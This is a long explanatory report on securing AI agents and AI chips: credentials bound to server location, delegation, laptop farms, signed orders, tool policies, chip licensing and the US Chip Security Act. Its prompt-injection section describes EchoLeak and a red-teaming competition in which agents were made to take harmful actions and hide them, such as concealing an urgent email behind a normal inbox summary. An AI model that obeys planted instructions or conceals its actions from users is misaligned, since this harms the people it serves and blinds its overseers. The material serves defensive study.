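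For a payment system, refusing access when in doubt is probably the right choice, since a delay usually does less harm than a leak of customers' records. The bank would still need a plan for outages. It could have staff take over the work, or keep a second approved server with a different location source. An emergency password that skipped the checks would be simpler, but it would be a bearer token, so anyone who stole it could use it.

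### Agents that delegate

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent. Suppose the Frankfurt agent asks a fraud-detection agent at a company in Dublin to examine some payments. If the Frankfurt agent passes on a bearer token, the Dublin agent can use it from anywhere and can pass it on again, so the bank loses the protection it had in Frankfurt. If the token instead needs a key in the Frankfurt server's TPM, the Dublin agent can't use it.

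The Dublin agent therefore needs its own credential, tied to its own server, with permission to read only the payments in question. The bank has to decide whether to approve Dublin as a second location. If it refuses, the Frankfurt agent could still fetch the payment records and send them to Dublin unless some other control prevents it, because location-bound credentials only restrict who can fetch the records.

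The payment system may also need to check on whose behalf the Dublin agent is acting. Krishnan and colleagues' draft covers where each agent runs, and they leave the record of which agent called which to a separate proposal called Actor Chain. Two more drafts, Asor's *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (2026) and Hassan's *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, cover attenuated delegation, in which an agent can pass on only some of its rights. All of these are early proposals, and in October 2026 an IETF mailing list still carried requests for reviewers for another.

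Delegation can also prolong access. Suppose each agent can give the next one a new one-hour credential just before its own expires. After three handovers, access that should have ended at 1 p.m. would last until almost 4 p.m. The issuer can prevent this by making every delegated credential expire no later than the original. If the Frankfurt server fails its location check, the Dublin agent then loses its access within an hour.

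## Who is giving the agent its instructions

A credential tied to the Frankfurt servers lets the payment system confirm that a request came from the approved agent, but not who told the agent to make it. An outsider might use an approved person's account or computer, plant instructions in material the agent reads, or take over a tool or partner agent it relies on. A defence against one of these attacks often does nothing to stop the others.

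### Laptop farms

The best evidence about the misuse of approved computers comes from human workers. For years, North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed names. The employer mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it on and connected to the internet so the worker can operate it from abroad. Homes that host these computers are called laptop farms.

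The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. Helpers kept hundreds of company computers in their homes, and six of them received a total of nearly $700,000. The scheme cost the victim companies at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other losses. One overseas worker accessed the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment over about ten weeks, and took data covered by US arms export controls.

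Figures for other cases come from the Justice Department, the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), and Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026).

| Case | Scale | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches in 16 states in October 2024 and June 2025 | 29 known or suspected laptop farms | Not given | About 200 computers seized |
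| Arizona woman sentenced, July 2025 | Over 300 companies | Over $17 million | 102 months in prison |
| Two New Jersey men sentenced, April 2026 | Over 100 companies, at least 80 stolen identities | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Raids in Texas, September 2026 | Over 40 homes | Not given | 187 laptops and other devices seized |

These employers had sent out genuine company computers, which were at addresses in the right country. A key stored in such a laptop would sign requests correctly, and a nearby landmark server would confirm the laptop's position. The helpers in the New Jersey case connected the laptops to KVM switches, which let someone elsewhere use a computer's keyboard, screen and mouse. An attestation report covers the software on the laptop, so it could reveal an unapproved remote-desktop program but would probably miss a device that behaves like an ordinary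 keyboard and screen.

If one of the Frankfurt bank's two approved employees were working for an outsider in this way, the outsider could direct the agent through typed instructions, without needing to steal the weights, forge a report or move a server.

The schemes have also adapted to better checks. The FBI's public notice *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) reports that the workers now keep fewer laptops in each home and use more homes. They pay Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings and submit fingerprints. Some workers get the job and then hire freelancers in other countries to do it, so the person doing the work may be neither the person the employer thinks it hired nor the North Korean worker who got the job.

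The FBI concludes that no single sign identifies these workers reliably. It recommends "identity in depth", which means combining many weak signals and repeating the checks throughout a person's employment. It also warns that aggressive checks are unusually likely to harm honest remote workers.

### Hostile text

An outsider can also direct an agent without any account or device, by putting instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. Forough and colleagues explain why agents are more exposed to this than ordinary programs. A programmer fixes an ordinary program's logic before it receives any data, whereas an agent's model selects the next step based on the text it receives. The agent's limits are often also text, and the model can't reliably distinguish its operator's words from a stranger's, so an attacker doesn't have to get past a password or a signature.

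In 2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a single malicious email to make the assistant send out sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Attestation of those servers would not have prevented such a leak, because Copilot's own software would have sent the data.

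The largest set of figures published in 2026 comes from a competition sponsored by AI developers and the UK's AISI and held on the platform of the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attackers controlled one piece of material in each of 41 scenarios, in which the agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

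In most of the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer to the user showed no sign of it. In one example, the agent hid an urgent email about a contract deadline and presented a normal-looking summary of the inbox. A bank employee who reads only the Frankfurt agent's reports might therefore not know that somebody else had directed it.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to guess. The competition did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, so changing supplier would not be a dependable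 defence.

A low rate per attempt is also less reassuring than it looks, since an attacker can send many emails. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.5%, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed 63% of the time if the attempts were independent, but real attempts are not. VentureBeat reported on the developer's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been very close to 100%, so attacks presumably failed in some test cases however often the attacker tried.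 Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, even without safeguards. The bank would therefore do better to give its agent a few narrow tools than to let it click around a screen as its staff do.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 got the best result at the time on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bounty for attacks on the harnesses that companies use, which should be a more realistic test than prepared conversations.

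### Compromised tools and partner agents

The Frankfurt agent also takes in whatever its tools and partner agents send back. An intruder might replace the software of the fraud-detection agent in Dublin, or change only the data it works from.

Attestation helps detect replaced software. Before accepting an answer, the Frankfurt harness can check the Dublin agent's measurement and require an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested machine. Forough and colleagues credit two of the systems they survey, Omega and AttestMCP, with directly protecting both tool calls and the authenticity of messages. AttestMCP adds attestation to the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tools.

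But an attested tool can still return harmful instructions. If somebody plants one in a database that the Dublin agent consults, the agent may repeat it to Frankfurt over an authentic connection. The bank then has the same problem as with a hostile email, except that the text comes from a partner it has approved.

Delegation makes this harder to detect. When one ordinary program calls another, it can pass on a token that lists exactly what the second may do. Agents often pass on a task's purpose only in words, which each agent along the way can misread or change. Attestation can show which software ran at every step, but Forough and colleagues point out that it can't show that the last action still served the original request. A compromised partner can also write false information into a memory that several agents share, where it may influence their work long after the bank has cut the partner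 off.

### Signed instructions

The bank can make its agent refuse orders that don't carry an approved employee's signature. Each employee gets a security key, a small device that signs messages and never releases its private key. To give an order, the employee's computer prepares a hash for the device to sign:

signed hash = H(instruction ‖ agent's identity ‖ sequence number ‖ expiry time)

The harness recomputes the hash and checks the signature before it passes the instruction to the model. The agent's identity stops an outsider from sending the same instruction to a different agent. The sequence number stops anyone from repeating an old instruction, and the expiry time stops them from holding one back until it would do damage. The signature has to cover the whole instruction, unlike the signatures on requests made with OAuth tokens, which leave out the request body. The harness also has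 to run in a TEE, since otherwise the cloud company could remove the check.

The signatures would stop someone who had only stolen a password, and they would stop the cloud company from inserting its own orders. They would also prevent a partner agent from pretending to speak for one of the two employees. The bank would have a record of which key approved each order, which would help an investigation.

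The security key can't verify who is using it or what they believe they are signing. An intruder with control of the employee's laptop could display one instruction and send another to the key. A key with its own small screen lets the employee check a short instruction, such as a payment to a named account, but people are unlikely to read a two-page prompt on it.

Signatures do very little against hostile text. An employee might sign the instruction "summarise today's correspondence", and the agent would then open an email containing a planted order. The harness can mark the email as unsigned, but the model still has to read it to write the summary, and may follow the order. Forough and colleagues likewise write that you cannot "sign your way out" of such an instruction.

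### The operator's device and location

The bank could also require the employee's laptop to pass attestation before the agent accepts an order from it. That would block stolen logins used on other computers, and laptops running software the bank hasn't approved. As the laptop farms show, it would not stop someone operating an approved laptop through external hardware.

A system can require evidence that the operator is in an approved place before allowing the most sensitive actions. Krishnan and colleagues list this use in the March version of their geofencing proposal, where administrators can act only after proving that they are in an allowed area. Equipment on a company's own premises could define that area. For ordinary access, the draft accepts proof from the user "or user device". Laptop farms exploit the difference between the two, since a laptop in New Jersey can prove where it is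 while its user is in another country.

A security key that needs a touch or a fingerprint requires a person to be there, so a thief with only remote control of the laptop could not use it. But the FBI has found helpers willing to give fingerprints and appear on camera, and touching a key is a much smaller favour. The touch shows that somebody was present, but it does not show whether that person chose the instruction.

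Being in a staffed office is better evidence, because a helper would have to get past a guard and sit among colleagues who know the real employee. The Frankfurt bank could let its employees ask routine questions from home but make them come to the office to change the agent's permissions, but then nobody could fix a badly configured agent at night without travelling to work. The bank would also need the payment agent to check the office's evidence itself, or an intruder could send the change straight to the server.

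### Tool policies and second approvals

Since the model may follow a planted order, the bank needs limits that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as the tool policies that blocked the attacks in the Omega tests. The Frankfurt policy might let the agent read only the current day's payment records and save reports only in one internal folder. The program that enforces these rules should run inside the TEE, so that the cloud company can't change them unnoticed.

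Isolating the agent's scratch computer also matters. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which over 75% of specially written hostile commands ran successfully on agents without this isolation.

The Frankfurt policy would block a planted order to email the payment records to a stranger, because the agent has no tool that sends email, but it would not block an order to leave one suspicious payment out of the daily report, because writing the report is the agent's job. The harmful actions used in the competition were also closely related to what the agent was already doing. Tighter rules would block more of these actions, but could also stop the agent from doing useful work.

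The bank can require a second person to approve actions that are permitted but dangerous. The policy program should take the exact payee and amount from the tool call and show them to the approver, because a hijacked agent may describe its actions as innocent. Approval requests also have to be rare, because someone who confirms two hundred actions a day will soon stop reading them.

Requiring a second employee's approval stops an outsider who controls one employee's laptop, but not one who also controls the approver's. The second case is a real possibility. An indictment described by the Justice Department in 2025 alleges that a Serbian company hired one North Korean worker on the recommendation of another, without knowing either's true identity. The bank should therefore pick an approver whom the first employee did not recruit, preferably someone its managers have met in person.

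| Defence | Approved account or device | Hostile text | Compromised tool or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed instructions | Stops a stolen password, but not someone who can use the security key | No protection | Stops forged orders, but not misleading answers |
| Attested operator device | Stops other computers and unapproved software, but not a laptop farm | No protection | No protection |
| Proof of presence | Stops purely remote control, but not a paid helper | No protection for routine work | No protection for routine work |
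| Fixed tool policy | Limits the damage if the outsider can't change the policy | Stops forbidden actions, but not misuse of permitted ones | Stops forbidden actions, but not misuse of permitted ones |
| Second approval | Stops an outsider who controls one employee | Stops harmful actions that a careful approver would recognise | Stops harmful actions that a careful approver would recognise |

Only the tool policy and second approval protect much against hostile text, and neither needs special hardware. Both are vulnerable to anyone who can edit the policy. An outsider with an approved laptop could widen the agent's permissions and then plant hostile instructions, so policy changes should get the strictest checks, with two people each signing in the office.

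### An agent that its owners cannot redirect

All these defences assume that some people should be able to command the agent. In October 2024, the AI developer Nous Research and Flashbots tested an agent that nobody could command through its accounts. They ran it in a TEE and gave it a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. The program set the account's password and created the wallet's key inside the TEE, so the developers had neither.

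The experiment showed that a TEE can take sole custody of an ordinary account designed for a person with a password. It also addressed the common suspicion that a human is writing the posts of AI personalities online. Outsiders could check the attestation for evidence that the developers couldn't log in and post under the agent's name. That evidence was only as reliable as the TEE and the published code. X could still suspend the account, and whoever hosted the machine could still turn it off.

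Because no employee has a login to steal, sole custody protects the agent against stolen employee logins, but not against hostile text. An agent that reads strangers' posts may follow instructions in them, and its owners can't log in to delete what it then writes or move its money somewhere safe.

Owners who give up control of an agent also lose the ability to correct honest mistakes. If the agent misunderstands its task, they can't give it a new task unless the original code allows that. If they fix a bug, the code's measurement changes, and the new version may be unable to open secrets that the TEE sealed for the old one. If the server fails and the only copy of the wallet's key was inside it, the money is gone. Turning the machine off stops the agent, but may permanently cut off access to everything it holds.

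The Frankfurt bank could adopt part of the idea by keeping the agent's passwords inside the TEE, where no employee can read them, while still letting employees give signed orders. Stopping the agent should be easier than redirecting it, because a wrongful stop usually causes a delay, while a wrongful order could expose customers' records. One employee's signature could be enough to suspend the agent, while changing its task or permissions could require two.

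The bank would also need a way to recover the accounts after a hardware failure. It could split a recovery key between two managers and store the halves in different safes. An outsider who obtained both halves could take over the accounts, so the bank would accept a small risk of theft to avoid losing access to the accounts permanently.

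## Limits built into AI chips, and the laws that would require them

The Frankfurt bank has set up its own software so that one employee's signature can stop its agent. The US government, which let the bank's GPUs leave the country, may want a way to find or stop them without the bank's cooperation. Researchers have proposed doing this with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of an AI chip that report on or limit its use to help enforce a rule.

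*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main proposals, drawing on a workshop held in August 2024. Some of the mechanisms let outsiders see how somebody is using AI chips, and others enforce a rule directly. If somebody drives the Frankfurt GPUs across a border and the chips only report their location, the agent keeps running until someone acts on the report. If the chips are built to shut down outside Germany, the agent stops automatically. Mistakes also do more harm with chips that shut down, because a false report leads to a phone call or an inspection, while a false shutdown stops the bank's payment agent.

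### A licence that runs out

The survey's main proposal for enforcement is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection because its owner can fetch a new licence every few weeks and load it like any other file.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which the licence is an allowance of calculations. A renewal could work like this:

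1. The chip generates a nonce, and the owner sends it to the licence issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the owner has met its conditions, which might include a recent location check. It then signs a licence containing the nonce and an allowance.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into its circuits. If the nonce matches too, the chip adds the allowance to a counter.
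4. The counter falls with every calculation. At zero, the chip blocks circuits that it needs in order to work, until a new licence arrives.

The nonce stops the owner from loading the same licence twice or using it on another chip. A less strict version could slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it, so the bank's agent would keep running, but more slowly, if the licence was renewed late.

How long a licence lasts depends on how hard the chip works:

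time until the chip stops = remaining allowance ÷ (calculations per second at full speed × share of full speed in use)

If each Frankfurt GPU can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, an allowance of 2.6 × 10²¹ per GPU would last 30 days at full speed and 90 days at a third of it. A thief who took the GPUs just after a renewal could use the full allowance before they stopped. A smaller allowance would leave the thief with less but, like a short key lease, would expose the bank more to an outage at the issuer. A licence with an expiry date would set a firmer time limit, but the chip would need a trustworthy clock. Clocks and secure power sources are among the components O'Gara and colleagues discuss.

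Petrie's design spreads the licence check over as many as 10,000 small blocks on the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry, so an owner couldn't bypass the check by disabling one of them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use under 400 million, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. The weakness, Ansari points out, is that the blocks are exposed across the whole surface of the chip, with no single protective barrier around them.

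Anyone who stole the issuer's private key could license any chip that accepts it, including smuggled ones. Nobody could replace the matching public key in chips already sold, because it is part of their circuits. If the issuer lost the private key and had no backup, honest owners could not renew their licenses.

### Limits on linking chips

Developers train the largest models on huge numbers of chips connected by fast links. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example. They suggest encrypting the traffic between chips, which could reveal the chips that are working together and, if a regulator required it, limit how many can connect. In a simple version, each chip would have a signed list of approved partners and would exchange keys only with those, so chips not on the list couldn't read the traffic.

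Such a limit would restrain training much more than agents. With a limit of eight chips, the Frankfurt agent couldn't run across its two servers, but with a limit of sixteen it would run as usual. Somebody with 100,000 chips in separate groups of sixteen could still run 6,250 copies of the agent at once, and the copies could cooperate by sending each other text, which doesn't need a fast link.

A developer might also train a model by dividing the work among many small groups connected by ordinary networks. Ansari counts this distributed training among the main threats to any policy that relies on controlling computing power.

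### The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee

The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the checks in a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. According to Ansari, this processor monitors every instruction and all the data going into and out of the AI chip. It could count calculations, check a licence or refuse a connection to an unapproved chip. The design is flexible because the parties that agreed on the rules can later change them in software, without replacing the chip.

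Suppose the bank, the model's developer and a regulator agreed that the Frankfurt GPUs would run in groups of no more than sixteen and load only models signed by the developer. When the harness sent a GPU a request to load a model, the guarantee processor would check the model's signature and the size of the GPU group before passing on the request. It could also sign a statement that the GPUs had followed the rules, so the regulator wouldn't need to see the payment records.

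Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the core of the guarantee processor, so that each party could inspect what it was relying on. One enclosure is easier to protect than 10,000 exposed blocks, but a successful attack on it would defeat every rule at once. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the checks would slow the chip. The slowdown could be considerable, because communication already causes most of the slowdown in confidential GPUs, and the guarantee processor would sit in the same path.

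The cheapest alternative would use the H100's existing counters for calculations, memory use and traffic between chips. NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest owner. Ansari suggests using such counters in the near term with cooperative cloud companies, and developing guarded processors for cases that need more assurance.

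### How ready these designs are

Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Mechanisms that are "currently deployable" have working prototypes or are already in use. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no new science. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. These are the ratings for the mechanisms that monitor computing:

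| Mechanism | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and hardware records | Currently deployable | Cover only one company's customers and miss privately owned machines |
| Software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable if the customer cooperates, otherwise near-term | Nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split their work among several companies |
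| Monitoring of electricity use | Currently deployable for rough detection | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing without further evidence |
| Counters on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

Regulators would like a counter on the chips because they now rely on what developers tell them. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. If each chip does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 10,000 chips would pass that threshold in about 12 days. The EU, the United States and the UK have no independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

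Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would most need, including counters and enforcement on the chip, are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. A project that began now would therefore take effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in few enough companies for this kind of control to be practical.

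The two papers differ on how hard it must be to tamper with the chips. O'Gara and colleagues call robust protection essential, possibly even against states. Ansari argues that regulators should aim to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. Ansari's standard makes sense for a declared data centre, where inspectors can check for broken seals. It would do little about smuggled chips, which no inspector will ever see, so those chips would have to withstand tampering.

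### Agents can run on other chips

All of these mechanisms govern chips. They bind an agent only if the agent can't run anywhere else.

O'Gara and colleagues want the mechanisms to focus on the few companies at the frontier of AI development, and they note that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. The rules would therefore leave nearly all other devices alone, which is an advantage for the policy but a drawback for controlling agents, because many of those devices can run a small model.

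If the Frankfurt agent used an open-weight model, someone could run the same model on older GPUs that have no licence check, or on chips from a country that doesn't require one. A private model is easier to restrict, because its developer could release the decryption key only to chips that enforce the licence. The licence would then limit how long those chips could run the model.

Even then, the harness and tools usually run on ordinary processors, which have no such licence. If the GPUs stopped, the harness could call a different model through an API and keep its access to the payment records.

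### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a congressman from Michigan, introduced a much more modest proposal, the Chip Security Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version of the Act as an addition to the House's annual defence bill on 28 June. It would order the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips exported to other countries or transferred within them. The mechanism has to show reliably whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. Commerce could accept:

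- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still controls all the chips;
- signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server;
- anything else that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could ask for different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the timetable would be:

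| Date | What Commerce would have to do |
|---|---|
| Late July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| Late September 2027 | Publish draft rules |
| End of 2027 | Issue final rules and require a mechanism on exported chips |
| End of 2028, then every year until 2031 | Assess whether the mechanisms need improving |
| Within two years of an assessment | Decide whether to require the improved mechanisms |

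The bill addresses a much broader question than the Frankfurt bank's. The bank wants to know whether its GPUs are in one building, while Commerce would want to know whether they have gone to a country such as China. If somebody moved the GPUs from Frankfurt to Zurich, they would be in the wrong place for the bank but not in a destination of concern.

The bill exempts much of the hardware that agents run on, including ordinary processors, network switches and chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. It also doesn't direct Commerce to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. The bill would therefore not affect an agent running in Texas, or one using a small model on a gaming computer anywhere.

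Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version for allowing "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because an owner who knows the date can prepare for it. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers had non-working replicas of servers ready for inspectors. Commerce could require surprise visits in a rule under the Act, since the word "periodic" doesn't rule them out.

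The duty on Commerce also appears to have weakened between March and June. The March text that Rehman quotes requires verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga's June text requires it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. The reporting requirement also became less certain. In March, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which supports the bill, listed a rule on mandatory reporting of credible information about diversion, but the June text provided only that the final rule "may" include a reporting requirement.

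### Does the bill rule out kill switches?

In this debate, geofencing means making a chip stop working outside an approved area. NVIDIA has objected to "kill switches", which would let somebody disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics of the bill of that name, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and security backdoors.

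The June text doesn't go that far. It states that "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms, such as kill switches and geofencing, that may hinder a chip's functions. The Act therefore doesn't order the Secretary of Commerce to require a kill switch, but this clause doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring one.

The difference matters because Huizenga's text also requires the later assessments to examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, and Commerce may then require the improved mechanisms it considers appropriate. A future Secretary who wanted an off-switch could try to justify it under that power. Opponents could reply that the clause shows what Congress intended, and a court might have to decide. The text also preserves Commerce's other existing enforcement powers.

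The bill therefore doesn't mandate kill switches or geofencing, as its supporters say, but they are wrong to call this a ban. To ban such mandates, Congress could write that the Secretary "may not require" these mechanisms. Under the same list, the Act also doesn't direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Petrie's licensing blocks and FlexHEG both need new hardware and can stop a chip from working, so they go well beyond what the bill would order.

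### The defence bill

The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December 2026. Its supporters hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. In November, lawmakers were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's version. The two chambers have to agree on a final text, which Rehman expected in December.

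The Commerce Department hasn't waited for Congress. In November, Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* that the department had released an interim final rule on AI chips.

### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA announced its own reporting system, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), the tool could also show which country the chips were in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

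The tool was optional at first. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* later described a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA went further and said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the tool is free and that NVIDIA is also setting up a national security team.

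EconoTimes reported that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement. It also reports that, according to CSET, location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Frankfurt from Shanghai, but not to distinguish between two data centres in Frankfurt.

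The requirement relies on NVIDIA's commercial power. A neocloud that wants more GPUs has a good reason to install the software, but a smuggler who bought servers through an intermediary does not, and may have no dealings with NVIDIA at all. Fleet Intelligence may still help expose a neocloud that passes its chips on, because the missing GPUs would stop reporting from the approved site.

### The Senate hearing

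On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, about smuggling and NVIDIA's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, reported that Huang accepted that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He believed this happened after NVIDIA had sold the chips to computer makers, and said NVIDIA had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or NVIDIA.

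Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but warned that some customers and countries might not accept it. This seriously limits a voluntary system, because those who refuse may include the people it is most important to cover. The risk of refusal could also be an argument for a law, since a law would apply the same condition to all of NVIDIA's American competitors.

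The hearing led to more investigation. Senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing members of NVIDIA's board, and the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Senators were also worried about remote access to chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass any location check. Huang told the committee that it is hard to know who the final users of computing power are when they are customers of NVIDIA's customers. Laptop farms create a similar problem. Martin reported that NVIDIA plans to apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide.

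### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said to him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond when the magazine asked about it.

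Foster's account is one side's memory of a private conversation, but NVIDIA's actions now support it. NVIDIA makes location software a condition for its customers, so it presumably thinks the software works. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

Trade associations have asked for proof that the technology works on a global scale before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can prove that without deploying the technology. The associations' objection is much weaker now that Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 GPUs, though a system that works for cooperative customers may still fail against an owner who attacks it. The bill also lets companies comply in other ways, such as through audits.

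The case for acting soon rests on the scale of chip smuggling. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. It argues that chip companies have little incentive to stop the smuggling themselves.

### Security holes and surveillance

Opponents compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read private messages. Security experts warned that criminals might exploit this access too, and the government abandoned the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location software wouldn't read the data on a chip, could be installed as an ordinary update, and would use the attestation features that NVIDIA's GPUs already have.

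This is a good answer for signal-delay checks, which need only a signed reply, but it isn't a guarantee. Any added software can contain flaws, and Huizenga's text requires Commerce to study whether improved mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. The comparison to the Clipper Chip fits licensing chips better, because they too would give one authority a secret with power over many machines, though the power would be to stop them rather than to read their data.

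On privacy, the Action Fund points out that chip operators already record each GPU's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about a company's work than a rough location does. It adds that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The June text would also let Commerce verify the location and ownership of exported chips itself, keep a record of where each one is and who is using it, and require companies to supply that information. The final rule could make companies report every check that fails to confirm a chip is where it should be. The Frankfurt bank might reasonably object to an American government register of the machines that process its customers' payments. The bill does require Commerce to explain how its rules would apply in countries with strict data and privacy laws.

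Limits that stop a chip would create a greater danger of abuse. O'Gara and colleagues warn that poorly designed mechanisms could help governments suppress legitimate activity. A government that controlled the licences could threaten to withhold them from another country in a trade dispute, so a European bank would have to plan for its payment system stopping through no fault of its own. Chipmakers could also use the limits for their own purposes. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA might want to stop customers from linking cheap gaming GPUs for AI training, which its terms of service forbid. They present this as a reason for companies to adopt the technology, but it may deter customers.

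### Lost sales

American trade groups also fear that foreign customers will buy untracked chips from other suppliers. Supporters expect the opposite, arguing that without location checks, the government has to choose between tolerating smuggling and blocking sales to whole regions where smugglers operate. The findings in the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggest that better detection could allow larger and simpler shipments to more countries. Huizenga's later text requires Commerce to recommend where it could relax controls on chips with these mechanisms.

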